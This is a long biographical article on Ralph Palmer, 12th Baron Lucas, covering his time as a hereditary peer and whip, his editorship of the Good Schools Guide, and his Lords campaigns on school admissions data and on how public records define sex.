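# Ralph Palmer, 12th Baron Lucas: career, the Good Schools Guide, and views on education, data and AI

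## From banking to government whip and hereditary peer

Ralph Palmer, 12th Baron Lucas (born 7 June 1951), is a British publisher and Conservative politician who sat in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, from 1992 to 2026. He held his seat through a title inherited from his mother. He was a government whip in the last years of John Major's government, and since 2000 he has edited The Good Schools Guide, which reviews schools for parents. He spent most of his parliamentary career on the back benches, where he took up education, planning, public data and, later, artificial intelligence. He was known in Parliament as Lord Lucas and uses the name Ralph Lucas in business.

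### Early career and succession

Lucas went to Eton and then read physics at Balliol College, Oxford. According to UK Parliament's *Experience*, he was an articled clerk (a trainee accountant) at Dearden Farrow from 1972 to 1976, then spent twelve years at S. G. Warburg, a London merchant bank. Policy Connect's *Lord Lucas*, a profile from a Westminster think tank, lists his earlier roles as "a merchant banker, a chartered accountant and a student physicist".

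Palmer inherited his title from his mother, Anne Palmer, 11th Baroness Lucas, who died in 1991. UK Parliament's *Mr Ralph Palmer* dates the title from 31 December of that year, and its *Parliamentary career* records that he joined the Lords on 21 February 1992. He did not need to be elected or appointed, because until 1999 most hereditary (inherited) titles gave their holders a seat in the Lords.

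Women can hold the Lucas barony. Lucas's mother held it, as did his maternal grandmother, Nan Ino Cooper, the 10th Baroness. Most hereditary titles pass only down the male line, a rule that Lucas later tried three times to change.

### In the whips' office

In 1994 Lucas became a Lord in Waiting, a government whip in the Lords whose title comes from the royal household. Whips tell their party's members which votes matter and try to make sure they turn up. Unlike Commons whips, who seldom speak in debates, Lords whips also answer questions, reply to debates and help take bills through, because the government has too few ministers in the upper house to cover every department.

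Thirty years later, Lucas was asking the questions and government whips were answering them. Parallel Parliament's *Lord Lucas*, a page that collects his votes, bills and questions, shows two whips, Baroness Twycross and Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, answering his written questions about the civil service.

He held the post until the Conservatives lost office in 1997. Policy Connect calls him a "government whip and education spokesman" for the later Major years. Parliament's career page lists eleven committees but no front-bench post, so the dates 1994 to 1997 come from biographical accounts.

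Whether Lucas was a "minister" depends on how loosely one uses the word. Lords whips belong to the government and answer for it in the chamber, and Policy Connect's *The Lord Inglewood* counts another peer's time as a whip under Major as part of his service as "a Minister". But Lucas did not run a department, and speaking for one in the Lords is a different job from deciding its policy, so "government whip who spoke on education" is more exact.

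Palmer can also be confused with Michael Lucas, Lord Lucas of Chilworth, who held a different title. Michael Lucas became a Lord in Waiting after the 1983 election, "answering for the Government on transport and the environment", as The Independent put it.

After Labour's victory in 1997, Lucas spoke for the Conservative opposition in the Lords on international development. He gave up the role in 1998 and moved to the back benches.

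### Keeping the seat after 1999

The House of Lords Act 1999 ended most hereditary peers' right to sit in the House. According to the House of Lords Library, it let up to 92 "excepted" hereditary peers stay. Two kept their seats because they held the ceremonial offices of earl marshal and lord great chamberlain. The hereditary peers in each party or group elected 75 of the other 90 from among themselves, and the whole House elected the remaining 15, who would be available to serve as deputy speakers and in similar posts. When an excepted peer later died or retired, a by-election among holders of hereditary titles filled the seat.

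Lucas won one of the elected places. His first period of membership ended and his second began on 11 November 1999, the day the Act became law.

He was active in the House of Lords. UK Parliament records 1,588 contributions from him in debates and other proceedings between December 1999 and March 2005. He served on committees dealing with animal experiments, civil emergencies, secondary legislation, seaside towns, climate change and digital subjects. According to Parallel Parliament, he spoke more than 22,000 words on a single planning bill in the Parliament elected in 2024.

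### How a Lords amendment works

A backbencher, who has no department or official policy to announce, can try to change other people's bills by tabling amendments, which means giving the text to the clerks, who publish it. At committee stage, members go through the bill's clauses in order. They usually withdraw their amendments after the minister replies, since their aim is often to get an explanation or a promise on the record. The House considers the bill again at report stage, when a member who is still dissatisfied can force a division, a recorded vote in which those in favour are "Contents" and those against are "Not Contents".

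Members of the House of Lords call for a vote by saying they would like to "test the opinion of the House". Lucas used the phrase after a debate on a devolution bill on 23 April 2026, six days before he lost his seat, according to Westminster Brief's *Lord Lucas*, an archive of his speeches.

The effect of a successful Lords amendment depends on where the bill began. If it started in the Commons, the amendment goes back to MPs, who can accept it, reject it or propose an alternative. The bill then goes back and forth between the Houses, a process called ping-pong, until both agree on one text. The Commons usually prevails because the government normally has a majority there, peers tend to give way to the elected chamber, and the Parliament Acts allow MPs to pass most bills without the Lords after a delay. If the bill started in the Lords, the amendment goes to the Commons as part of the text,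 and MPs who dislike it have to remove it.

### The apology clause

The Compensation Bill, which dealt partly with the law of negligence, started in the Lords. Accounts of Lucas's career credit him with adding the "Lucas amendment", now section 2 of the Compensation Act 2006. Under it, "an apology, an offer of treatment or other redress" does "not of itself amount to an admission" of negligence or breach of statutory duty (a duty imposed by legislation).

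The credit needs some qualification. UK Parliament's *Compensation Bill [HL]* (2006), the record of the vote on 7 March 2006, lists Lord Hunt of Wirral, another Conservative, as the member who moved the clause. Peers passed it by 157 to 144, defeating the Labour government. Lucas was one of 85 Conservatives who voted for it, alongside 44 Liberal Democrats and no Labour peers. He may well have argued for the idea before the vote, but a division list would not show that.

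A hospital that has harmed a patient may want to apologise, and sometimes an apology is most of what the patient wants, but the hospital's lawyers worry that a court will treat it as an admission of liability. Insurers had the same worry about paying for early treatment. The clause addressed both worries. In Insurance Times' *Insurers will be able to offer rehabilitation without admitting liability*, Steve Thomas of the insurer Zurich said, "A big barrier to rehabilitation has been lifted." Insurance Post's *Sorry clause gets thumbs up* reported that the clause would go to the Commons intact, and the bill became law that July.

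The clause probably changed less than Thomas hoped. The explanatory notes to the *Compensation Act 2006* describe section 2 as "intended to reflect the existing law". Judges already held that an apology was not necessarily an admission, so the clause could work only by reassuring people, and the available evidence suggests that few felt reassured. In the Ministry of Justice's 2024 consultation paper, *Reforming the Law of Apologies in Civil Proceedings in England and Wales*, the minister Lord Bellamy reported a general view that the law had had "very little impact". The ministry had no data on how often anyone relied on section 2 and knew of no significant court cases about it.

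The words "of itself" are a large part of the difficulty because they protect only the bare apology. If the hospital writes "we are sorry, we gave you the wrong drug", the patient can still rely on the second half of the sentence, so a cautious lawyer will still advise silence. Scotland went further in 2016 and barred the use of an apology as evidence of liability, but the ministry noted that this also seemed to have little effect. Perhaps the reluctance to apologise has less to do with statutory wording than reformers suppose.

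Section 2 also does not mention vicarious liability, where an organisation is legally responsible for a wrong committed by someone else, usually an employee. Most claims over child sexual abuse now take that form, and in 2019 the Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse asked the government to make clear that section 2 covered them. *Reforming the Law of Apologies in Civil Proceedings in England and Wales* (2025), the Ministry of Justice's response to the consultation, promised legislation "when parliamentary time allows" to make this clear and to define an apology.

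### Three bills on daughters and titles

Lucas's other long-running cause began with his own bill as a backbencher. Having inherited his title through two generations of women, he wanted to change the rule that passes most titles to the nearest male relative, even when the holder has daughters.

Parallel Parliament lists three bills. The first, in June 2012, would have let female heirs succeed to hereditary peerages. The second, the Equality (Titles) Bill, repeated that proposal and also dealt with honours. A knight's wife may call herself Lady, but a dame's husband gets no title, so the bill would have let husbands and civil partners use an equivalent one. It reached a committee sitting on 6 December 2013. The third, in January 2020, also covered baronetcies (inherited titles that never carried a seat in the Lords) and who could stand for election as a hereditary member.

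None of the bills became law. The first and third got no further than first reading, where the House hears a bill's title without debating it. The second stopped in committee. There is no record of any of them losing a vote, so they probably ran out of time. Backbenchers' bills in the Lords get a limited number of sittings, mostly on Fridays, and a bill fails if the session ends before both Houses have passed it. A government that wanted the change could have made time for it. In 2013 Parliament passed a government bill that ended the preference for sons in the succession to the throne, but it did not change the rules for peerages.

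The case for letting more women inherit titles concerned Parliament as well as fairness within titled families. While an inherited title qualified its holder to compete for a seat in Parliament, a rule favouring sons also affected who could make law. According to the House of Lords Library, all 85 excepted hereditary peers sitting on 10 March 2026 were men. Lucas wanted to let more women inherit, whereas the Labour government that took office in 2024 wanted to abolish the seats.

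He continued these efforts while that abolition was going through Parliament. On 9 July 2025 the Earl of Devon moved a new clause headed "Report: principles of gender equality". UK Parliament's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Bill* (2025) lists Lucas among the 11 members who voted for it; 126 voted against.

### The argument over hereditary seats

The government had introduced the House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Bill in September 2024 to carry out a manifesto promise, on the principle that nobody should make law because of who their parents were. Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Bill* quotes a minister telling MPs that it meant "completing the work that we began 25 years ago". The bill also served Labour's party interest, whether or not that influenced anyone. Of the 85 hereditary peers left in March 2026, 44 were Conservatives and four were Labour.

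Few of the bill's opponents needed to defend inheritance itself, because they could argue that the sitting hereditary peers were useful and that the House would do its job worse without them. On 2 July 2025 the Conservative Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay moved an amendment to end the by-elections but let the sitting hereditary peers stay, so that the hereditary places would disappear one by one. It passed by 280 to 243, according to Church in Parliament's *Votes* (2025). MPs rejected it on 4 September by 336 to 77. The minister in charge said the Lords' changes "serve to undermine the core purpose of the Bill", as quoted in Valerie Vaz MP's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Bill* (2025).

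In a separate vote on 2 July, Lucas broke with most of his party to support an amendment from Lord Newby, a Liberal Democrat, that would have required ministers to bring forward plans for a House with "directly elected members". The amendment lost by 84 votes to 263. UK Parliament's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Bill* (2025) puts Lucas among 23 Conservatives in favour, with 83 against.

Conservatives with inherited seats supported Newby by 11 to six, while Conservative life peers, who are appointed for life, opposed him by 77 to 12. The hereditary members were about to leave the House, so they had little to lose from elections. Some may have wanted to embarrass a government that was removing one unelected group and leaving a much larger one in place, and others may have believed in an elected House. The vote does not show which of these reasons Lucas had. He rarely voted against his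 party, though. In the first 110 divisions he took part in after the 2024 election, Parallel Parliament found only one other vote against his party's majority, on rules about foreign powers and newspaper ownership.

### Exclusion in 2026

The bill finished its passage through the Lords on 10 March 2026 and became law eight days later. By then, Baroness Smith of Basildon, the leader of the House, had accepted that the Conservatives relied on hereditary peers on their front bench and in committees, and had promised the party some life peerages to fill as it chose.

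That answered the practical objection without keeping the hereditary principle, but it did not keep the longest-serving members in the House. According to the House of Lords Library's list, 15 of the 44 Conservatives received life peerages in May 2026, and nine of those 15 had been in the House for less than eight years. The party seems to have valued current usefulness more than length of service.

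Lucas's membership ended with the parliamentary session on 29 April 2026, after 34 years and two months. He had voted in five divisions on 27 April, the last of the 1,620 votes recorded for him in UK Parliament's *Lord Lucas*. He was not among those who had received life peerages by 23 July 2026, according to the Library's list. He keeps his title, but it no longer gives him any right to a seat. Westminster Brief's *House of Lords Commission* (2026) records a proposal to give the departing hereditary peers the same access to the House as retired members.

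## The Good Schools Guide and the case for better school data

Lucas ran the Good Schools Guide for most of his time in the Lords. He learned a good deal from it about how parents choose schools, and it also gave him a commercial interest in some of the things he asked ministers to do.

### How Lucas came to run the Guide

*Beginnings*, the Good Schools Guide's account of its own history, starts in 1983 at Harpers & Queen, a society magazine whose articles on schools had brought in sacks of letters. The magazine asked Sarah Drummond, the freelance journalist who had written many of the articles, whether the subject could make a book, and she recruited another journalist, Amanda Atha. Drummond recalled that until then parents had a yearbook of names and addresses, but "you can't tell a thing about a school from that".

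The two women and a small team spent three years visiting schools. The Independent Schools Joint Council advised its member schools not to cooperate, and two refused to let the reviewers in. The team went to open days anyway, posing as the parents of invented children and asking the real parents for their views. The Guide's reviewers still occasionally do this. The first edition appeared in November 1986 with 253 reviews.

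Lucas joined the Guide in 1995 and became editor-in-chief in 2000, according to Schools Show's short profile *Ralph Lucas*. His wife, Atha, died that year, and he took over the Guide's ownership and publishing. He added books on special educational needs and American universities, and an international edition. The Good Schools Guide's *History* shows that the number of reviews rose from 677 in 2005 to 1,153 in 2015. The last full printed edition came out in 2019, and the website now has more than 1,600 reviews and 90 writers.

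Lucas appears to still own the Guide, since its histories run to the launch of a new website in 2025 and mention no later owner. Others do much of the editing. In January 2024 Melanie Sanderson was managing editor, with separate editors for special needs and international schools. Lucas mainly managed the business and spoke for it, though he still visited a few schools a year. He also did most of the programming behind the site's summaries of school data, which may be why he so often told ministers that a data problem was easy to fix.

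### How it chooses schools

The Good Schools Guide reviews only schools that its editors would recommend. Its *How we select our schools* (2024) defines a good school as one that serves its pupils and parents effectively, will probably continue to do so for the next decade, and would suit a child likely to flourish there. Reviewers consider exam results and inspection reports but give most weight to what parents tell them. They visit every school, interview the head and talk to pupils, according to the Guide's *About us*.

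This makes it hard to judge a school that is missing from the Guide. The editors may have considered and rejected it, or they may never have visited. They describe their selection as "a personal one" and accept that many good schools are not included.

The Guide's first edition included ten state schools, or 4 per cent of the total. By 2016 it had more than 300 among about 1,200 schools, and by 2019 nearly 400 among roughly 1,300. The Guide still leans heavily towards the private sector, since state schools teach roughly nine in ten British children. It does not review state primary schools.

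### Money from schools

Parents pay the Guide for subscriptions, books and one-to-one advice from its consultants, who help hundreds of families a year. Schools with a review can also pay to advertise, and they need a licence from the Guide to publish the review on their own websites.

The Good Schools Guide's *School selection process* states that no school can pay to get in or to stay out, and that schools therefore have "no influence over what we write about them". The first claim is specific, and there is no evidence against it. The second is harder to accept in full. Schools are more likely to license a favourable review than a critical one, so selling licences gives the Guide a slight financial incentive to be favourable, even if no reviewer ever thinks about it. How much this matters depends on how much of the Guide's income comes from schools, and its selection policy gives no figure.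 The Guide does, however, print criticism in its reviews, and its editors do drop schools.

### Lucas on state and private schools

In February 2016 newspapers and the BBC reported Lucas's view that state schools had improved enough to threaten private ones, whose fees had risen steeply. He said that fighting and drug use among pupils at state schools in west London had put him off sending his own children to one in the 1980s. He credited the improvement since then to the work of several generations, and praised schools such as Highbury Grove, a London comprehensive.

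The writer Melissa Benn, who campaigns for comprehensive schools, objected on her own site and on the Local Schools Network, a website that defends state education. In *Hold the front page!*, she pointed out that many reports called Lucas an Etonian and a hereditary peer but few mentioned that he was a Conservative. The Conservatives were in government, and the Department for Education had already called his remarks a "ringing endorsement" of its policies. Henry Stewart, also of the Local Schools Network, had written about Lucas's politics before.

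Benn was right that readers should have been told his party, though that mainly reflects on the journalists. She also questioned the evidence. She thought the coverage dwelt on schools in wealthy parts of cities, which had advantages in admissions, money and publicity. Private schools had also reported 517,113 pupils the previous May, the most since records began 40 years earlier, so it was hard to argue that they were in decline. Small and medium-sized private schools outside London were struggling, but Benn noted that newspapers had run the same story in 2009.

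The Guide's own numbers do not settle the matter either, because its editors choose which schools to visit. A rising count of state schools could mean that the schools got better or that the editors started looking harder, and probably both happened.

Lucas did not always support Conservative school policy, however. In September 2016, as Theresa May's government prepared to allow more grammar schools, which select pupils by exam, he urged ministers to encourage schools to offer some places by ballot instead. In the same speech he called the exclusion of some exams from the published performance tables an "imposed" idiocy, and named his "great friend" Nick Gibb, the Conservative schools minister, as one of those responsible.

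### Why he wanted a public register of admissions

That speech was mostly about admissions rules, which decide who gets a place when a school has too many applicants. The speech, which Parallel Parliament (2016) reproduces in full, is the best statement of an argument that Lucas repeated for the next nine years.

State schools in England have different admissions rules. Many favour children who live nearby, but Lucas thought schools measured distance in about six different ways. Some give priority to pupils from particular "feeder" schools, some select a portion of their intake, and some draw lots. Others use banding, in which they test applicants, sort them into ability bands and take a set share from each.

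Parents once found most of this in a booklet from their local council. The booklets worked while councils set the rules for most schools, but academies, which are state schools outside council control, set their own. Lucas told peers in Parallel Parliament's *School Admissions Code 2021 Debate* (2021) that a typical booklet now referred parents to the school. Parents then had to collect each school's rules, compare them with the previous year's and guess how they had worked in practice. Families near a council boundary had to work with two formats. One company had tried to gather the data nationally, at a cost of £250,000, before so many schools set their own rules.

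Parents with time and contacts can find out which schools hold ballots and which band gives their child the best chance. Parents without either fall back on the nearest school because it is the only one they can be sure of. "You can get into some very good schools on some very odd criteria," Lucas said, but only if you know about them. The same problem undermined attempts to help poorer families, as schools that offered places by ballot found that advantaged families were still the ones applying.

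He also expected the data to keep schools honest. A council would send an academy a list of applicants and get back a list of those accepted, with no explanation of how the academy had chosen them. If the rules and results were public, disappointed parents could check whether the school had treated them fairly.

Lord Storey, a Liberal Democrat, accepted in the 2021 debate that bringing the data together would help parents. But Parallel Parliament records that he also recalled a comprehensive built in the early 1970s with excellent equipment and room for ten classes a year. It ended up with one and a half, while suburban schools had huge waiting lists. A register cannot create places at popular schools, and it might send them even more applicants, though it could still make the chances of getting in fairer. Lucas also claimed that better-informed choice would improve schools generally, but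 he did not give enough evidence for this.

### The admissions amendment and the replies

Lucas tried to create the register by amending the Data (Use and Access) Bill ("the data Bill"), which the government introduced in the Lords in October 2024. His amendment, in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2024), would have required every admissions authority in England to send its rules for the coming year and the results of its latest admissions round, in a common format, to a public online register by 1 September each year.

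On 3 December he told the committee that someone of "medium talent" could design the database in about a day, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2024). In 2021 he had estimated that each council would need five minutes to hand over its data. Both estimates look far too low. If schools measure distance in six ways, someone has to decide how one register will record them all, and then chase the schools that get it wrong. But even if the work took a hundred times as long as Lucas estimated, it would come to a few months of design and about a day for each council, which is a small amount of work for a national service.

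He did not press the amendment. He said that councils were failing to publish what the law already required, and that neither the last government nor this one had made them do it. The next day he asked ministers in a written question what they knew about the problem.

The education minister, Baroness Smith of Malvern, replied on 19 December that councils must publish a prospectus covering the admission arrangements of every state-funded school in their area and the number of parents who had named each school the year before (Parallel Parliament, *Schools*, 2024). She added that her department did not routinely check that they did. Parents could complain to the council and then to an ombudsman, and the education secretary could order a council to comply.

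The minister described the duty but did not answer Lucas's main complaint, which was that councils were ignoring it. A complaints system is also a poor remedy, because the parents who most need the prospectus are the least likely to spend months pursuing a complaint. Even a complete prospectus would leave a gap, since the number of applicants shows how popular a school is but not whether a child living a mile away would have got in.

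An earlier ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament supports his case that this is feasible. Councils already hold data on the latest admissions round because they receive the applications and send out the offers. They may not know how an academy ranked its applicants, but they have much of the data needed.

Lucas raised the matter again during debates on the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill. When a minister doubted that parents still needed a written prospectus, he replied that a website or PDF would do. After her challenge, he had checked a few schools' websites and could not find the information there either. She invited him to discuss it with her afterwards, and he accepted, according to Parallel Parliament's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill*.

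By then others were asking for similar data. Baroness Burt of Solihull proposed that the government collect and publish the admissions criteria of all state schools. Comprehensive Future, a group that campaigns against selection, explained in *Baroness Burt of Solihull* that the department recorded which schools were fully selective grammar schools but held no national data on faith requirements, aptitude tests, feeder schools or banding. Burt returned to the subject in February 2026 with an amendment on faith admissions, according to Humanists UK's *‘Missing data’ on faith school admissions undermines parental choice* (2026). A single register could have served both Lucas, who wanted parents to be able to use the rules, and these campaigners, who wanted to show whom the rules kept out.

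### Did he stand to gain?

Lucas declared his interest in November 2024, when he told the Lords that the Guide made him "an extensive user of government schools data" (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Lord Lucas contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, 2024). In 2021 he had predicted that companies, probably including his own, would scramble to build free tools from the admissions data.

It is less clear that he would have made money from it. In 2016 he expected property websites to want the data first, which would force the Guide and its competitors to spend heavily to keep up. He thought that "would be no bad thing". The Guide sells advice on state schools and admissions appeals, and some of that advice is valuable because the rules are hard to follow. A good public register would have given the Guide new material but also made some of its expertise easier to find elsewhere.

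### Asking graduates about their courses

Lucas's other education proposal for the data Bill concerned the Student Loans Company, which lends to students on the government's behalf and stays in touch with them while they repay. He wanted the company to ask graduates, a few years on, what they thought of their courses, so that universities could improve them. He said universities lost interest in their students once they left, "until they are old enough to get donations out of". The company had told him that data protection rules barred it from contacting borrowers for this purpose.

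His amendment would have let ministers require any organisation holding customer data to contact those customers. He withdrew it after the minister assured him the bill already covered the point. But when he asked whether the government would use the power to collect data on graduates' careers, Baroness Smith of Malvern said it had "no plans" to do so.

Her answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Higher Education* (2024), listed existing sources of data. The Graduate Outcomes survey helps the universities regulator check that at least 60 per cent of a university's students go on to professional work or further study within 15 months. The National Student Survey collects students' opinions. An official website combines these results with earnings data for people choosing a course.

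A Conservative government had rejected a similar idea in 2021. Lord Willetts, a former universities minister, wanted universities to reach their graduates through the company to promote lifelong learning, and to receive anonymised data on their earnings, according to Parallel Parliament's *Skills and Post-16 Education Bill [HL] Debate* (2021). The government's minister replied that this would fundamentally change the company's role. She added that the government already published earnings up to five years after graduation, from a database that included graduates who had never taken out a loan, according to Parallel Parliament's *Skills and Post-16 Education Bill [HL]*.

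That is a good answer about what graduates earn, but Lucas also wanted their later views on their courses. A nurse five years into the job could tell a university which parts of her course had been useful and which had wasted her time. Salary records don't contain that information, and a survey of graduates at 15 months comes too early for much of it. Universities could ask their former students themselves, and Lucas did not explain why the loans company would get more or better replies.

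### Pupil records and home education

Lucas also used the national pupil database, the Department for Education's records on pupils in England, which people can study if their application is approved. He declared this when he supported calls for a code of practice on children's data in education (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*). He wanted clear safeguards so that researchers could make more use of the records. He complained that much of what schools knew about how children learn sat in "little silos", where nobody could use it nationally.

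He was more wary when the state wanted information about children outside school. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill required councils to keep registers of these children, many of whom learn at home. Lucas and Lord Wei proposed removing some of the required details to find out "why this data is needed and how it will be used", according to UK Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill*. Another of Lucas's amendments would have stopped ministers from dictating how councils kept the registers, and a third would have restricted the sharing of information about individual children.

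The government resisted, and on 2 September 2025 a minister defended the power over how councils kept their registers as a way to make them accurate and consistent (Parallel Parliament, *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate*, 2025). The government defended data sharing by saying that officials needed to compare individual records to find children who had dropped out of sight after moving house or changing schools (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The Earl of Effingham, a fellow Conservative, thought that Lucas and Wei had raised "valid points" about the national use of the data, but he was cautious about a related proposal for a "transparency register" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

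Lucas's proposal to keep home-educated children's data in a silo is in some tension with his earlier regret that schools' data on children stayed in silos. He could fairly answer that research on pupils doesn't need names, whereas the new registers existed to identify particular families. But his argument for consistent data still seems to apply to councils' registers as much as to their admissions booklets.

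In July 2025 he asked how often parents had appealed against school attendance orders, which councils use to make parents send a child to a named school. Ministers refused to give the figures because so few had appealed that the figures might identify them. The department did answer his question about complaints against council-maintained schools. From 2013 to 2024 it counted 3,420 that it could consider and upheld 376 at least in part, according to Parallel Parliament. It had never used its legal power to direct a school over a complaint.

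The government later reduced the paperwork for the home-education registers, as The Christian Institute's *Govt pares back home-ed register bureaucracy from Children and Schools Bill* reported. The institute, a campaign group, had commissioned a barrister, Aidan O'Neill, who questioned whether the registers were compatible with human rights and data protection law. Lucas had also pressed for less data collection, but several peers and outside groups had objected too, so it is hard to credit the change to him.

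## The dispute over defining sex and other personal data

Lucas's admissions register depended on public bodies sharing the information they held. He also doubted that this information was accurate, and tabled three more amendments to the data Bill to address that. The amendments grew out of a general concern about public records, but the dispute narrowed to one item, sex. The Lords defeated the government on it four times between January and May 2025, and the Commons reversed each defeat.

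### What a digital verification service does

A digital verification service confirms a fact about a person online. A pub customer who wants to prove she is over 18 might ask a company's app to check her date of birth against her passport record and send the pub the result. The data Bill let public bodies pass such records to registered companies through an "information gateway". To be certified, companies must follow the government's trust framework, and independent auditors check that they do.

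A company can pass its audit and still give a wrong answer if the public record is wrong. Lucas wanted to intervene in government record-keeping, but Lord Vallance, the science minister, told peers that the measures "do not intervene in how government departments record and store identity data" (Parallel Parliament).

### The correction in the margin

On 21 January 2025 Lucas told the Lords about a baby girl from Sutton-in-Ashfield, Nottinghamshire, whose birth registration mistakenly gave her sex as male. The law allowed her family to correct the error only with a note in the margin. Anyone who reads the paper certificate also sees the note, but a database keeps the original entry and the note in separate fields. Lucas said that the field for her sex still read "male". A company that asked for her sex would get the wrong answer.

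He thought few people would look at the note, and that nobody could rely on AI systems to look either. A modern AI system could easily read the note if it had it. But when a company asks for one field, the register office sends only that field, and better software at the company can't recover the missing note.

The UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved on Report* (2025) gives the text of two amendments Lucas tabled with Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom, a fellow Conservative. Amendment 6 would have made ministers assess, while preparing the trust framework, whether 15 public bodies "reliably ascertain" the personal data they collect, record and share. The bodies included the Passport Office, the driving licence agency, the General Register Office and the NHS database of patients' details.

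Amendment 8 would have stopped a public body from sending information through the gateway unless it was clearly defined and came with metadata describing what it was and how the body collected it. The body would also have had to attest either that the information was accurate when recorded and had not been changed since, or that it had been lawfully corrected and was accurate at that point.

Under amendment 8, the register office could not have vouched for "male" as the baby's sex, so it would have had to send the correction or nothing. This was Lucas's best example because it did not involve gender identity and nobody disputed the facts. Vallance did not mention it in his reply.

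### Sex and gender in one field

Most of the debate concerned people who had deliberately changed their recorded sex. Lucas said that since the 1960s the Passport Office had let people replace their sex with their self-identified gender, and that until recently it had kept no central record of who had done so. He added that his late wife had once altered her date of birth on her passport, but that he thought sex "rather more serious".

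Arbuthnot said at least 3,000 people had changed the sex on their passports in five years, and at least 15,000 had changed it on their driving licences in six. He said the NHS did not know how many patients had changed the sex on their NHS records, and that perhaps 100,000 people were listed as male in one public record and female in another.

He feared that fraud checks might treat a person with mismatched records as having a fake identity, and that doctors might misread symptoms or prescribe the wrong treatment. He also feared that police might search the wrong records, and that the service that checks the criminal records of people who work with children might fail to match an applicant to a conviction. The Earl of Erroll, a crossbencher (a peer who belongs to no party), added that medical research would suffer if some participants were not the sex the researchers thought.

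Lucas was more concerned with everyday uses. Many patients want someone of their own sex to give them intimate care, and a club might reasonably keep a communal changing room for women. If staff relied on an app to check someone's sex, a person whose sex the app got wrong would find it very hard to argue. He expected AI to spread such mistakes further, and concluded that "tech-enabled should mean truth-enabled."

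The medical argument is the strongest of these, since a doctor may need to know a patient's sex however few patients have changed their records. The scale of the wider problem is less certain. Arbuthnot gave no source for the figure of 100,000, which is far above the number of passport and licence changes he counted. NHS changes, which he did not count, could explain some of the gap. Neither he nor Lucas cited a verification service that had reported someone's sex incorrectly.

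### What the government said in January

Vallance agreed that the data had to be right, but he thought the amendments unnecessary. Data protection law already required public bodies to keep personal data accurate and, where relevant, up to date. A standard called Good Practice Guide 45 already set out how verification companies should judge whether a source was reliable. A group from the Home Office, the tax authority, NHS England, the police and others was working out a common way to record facts about a person. A separate duty in this bill might duplicate or conflict with existing law, and he preferred to deal with these matters together.

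Arbuthnot asked Vallance whether passports and driving licences sometimes gave the wrong sex. Vallance did not answer directly but said, "we must have a single version of the truth on this". His opponents quoted that line back to him for months.

Lord Clement-Jones, for the Liberal Democrats, had some sympathy with the aim of accurate records but would not vote for the amendments because he did not want "a battle and a culture war opportunity". Lucas replied that the amendments were about AI and "the fundamentals of digital". He then joked that he would like to "self-identify as a life Peer", since the government was about to remove him as a hereditary one.

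Neither amendment mentions sex, and the baby's case shows that the problem is not limited to sex. But the speeches supporting the amendments were largely about sex and gender, and a joke about self-identification would not have convinced Clement-Jones that he had misjudged the mood of the debate.

Peers passed amendment 6 by 205 votes to 159 and then accepted amendment 8 without a vote.

### The data dictionary

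Lucas's third amendment concerned how the data in the records is defined. He first proposed a data dictionary in committee on 3 December 2024. Sex Matters, a charity that campaigns for clarity about sex in law, welcomed the proposal in *The government's Data Bill* as one of three possible solutions to unreliable data and called the minister's response "disappointing". Lucas brought the proposal back on 28 January 2025 as amendment 67, which would have let ministers set definitions for "core personal data attributes" and require public authorities to use them (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

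Lucas said that age was about the only personal characteristic that people could trust. Some people changed their names to hide criminal convictions, he said, and parents gave false addresses to get their children into the schools they wanted. Disability, ethnicity, sexuality and religion all depended on what people said about themselves, and he thought that governments should understand this before basing policy on the figures. A dictionary would not solve all of these problems, because parents who give a false address already know what "address" means.

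He then turned to sex, which he called simple: "there are only two sexes". Public bodies used it to decide which prison to put someone in, to record crime and to provide safe spaces for women. Women had also faced disadvantages at work and in medicine, where doctors had set standards of care with men in mind. Nobody could measure these disadvantages properly with muddled data. He argued that accurate records would also improve healthcare for trans people.

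Arbuthnot thought this amendment "should be easy", because it said only that ministers "may" make regulations. Vallance replied that the government's statisticians had published a plan for new standards on sex and gender the month before, and that Professor Alice Sullivan's review of official data on the subject would be published soon. The Liberal Democrats were content with his earlier assurance about a single version of the truth, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025).

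Lucas welcomed the government's direction but still wanted the power, since "we only get a Bill every now and again". He called a vote, saying he would hate the peers opposite to have stayed late for nothing, and won by 120 to 105. UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) shows that 116 of the 120 were Conservatives and 100 of the 105 were Labour. Only two crossbenchers voted, one on each side, so the result owed more to Conservative turnout than to wider agreement in the House.

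Arbuthnot's point about "may" was a good answer to the complaint that the amendment was premature, because ministers could have taken the power and waited for their statisticians to finish before using it. Vallance raised a better objection in May. Regulations made under the power would have become law unless Parliament rejected them, which is a weak check on a minister who could redefine sex for every public body in the country.

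Both sides had argued the opposite way in January, when Lucas agreed with Clement-Jones that Parliament should examine the trust framework and Vallance insisted that the document was too technical to need parliamentary scrutiny. Vallance could fairly say that the meaning of sex affects people's rights more than an auditing standard does. Lucas did not explain why his definitions needed less scrutiny than the framework.

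### Can one definition serve every use?

*Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025), a letter from the data protection minister, Chris Bryant, to the Conservative MP Caroline Johnson, sets out the government's main argument against a single definition. Bryant wrote that the law requires data to be accurate for the purpose it is used for. An old address, for example, is still accurate as a record of where a person used to live, provided the record says it is old. He argued that public bodies need different facts for different jobs, and that it would often be disproportionate to ask people about their sex or gender and whether it had changed.

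This argument has some force against a rule that every organisation must record everyone's sex at birth. It has less against a dictionary, which can have separate entries for sex and gender. Erroll had proposed this, with one field for sex, which doctors and researchers would use, and another for gender, which people could show on documents such as passports. An organisation that needed to know only people's gender would not have to ask them their sex.

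Bryant's test also depends on knowing what a field means. In his February letter, he wrote that people could "already prove their sex using their passport". On 12 May Vallance told the Lords that nobody could use passport data to check biological sex, because passports did not record it (Parallel Parliament). The two ministers, from the same department and discussing the same bill, were using "sex" in different senses, which strongly supports Lucas's argument for writing the definition down.

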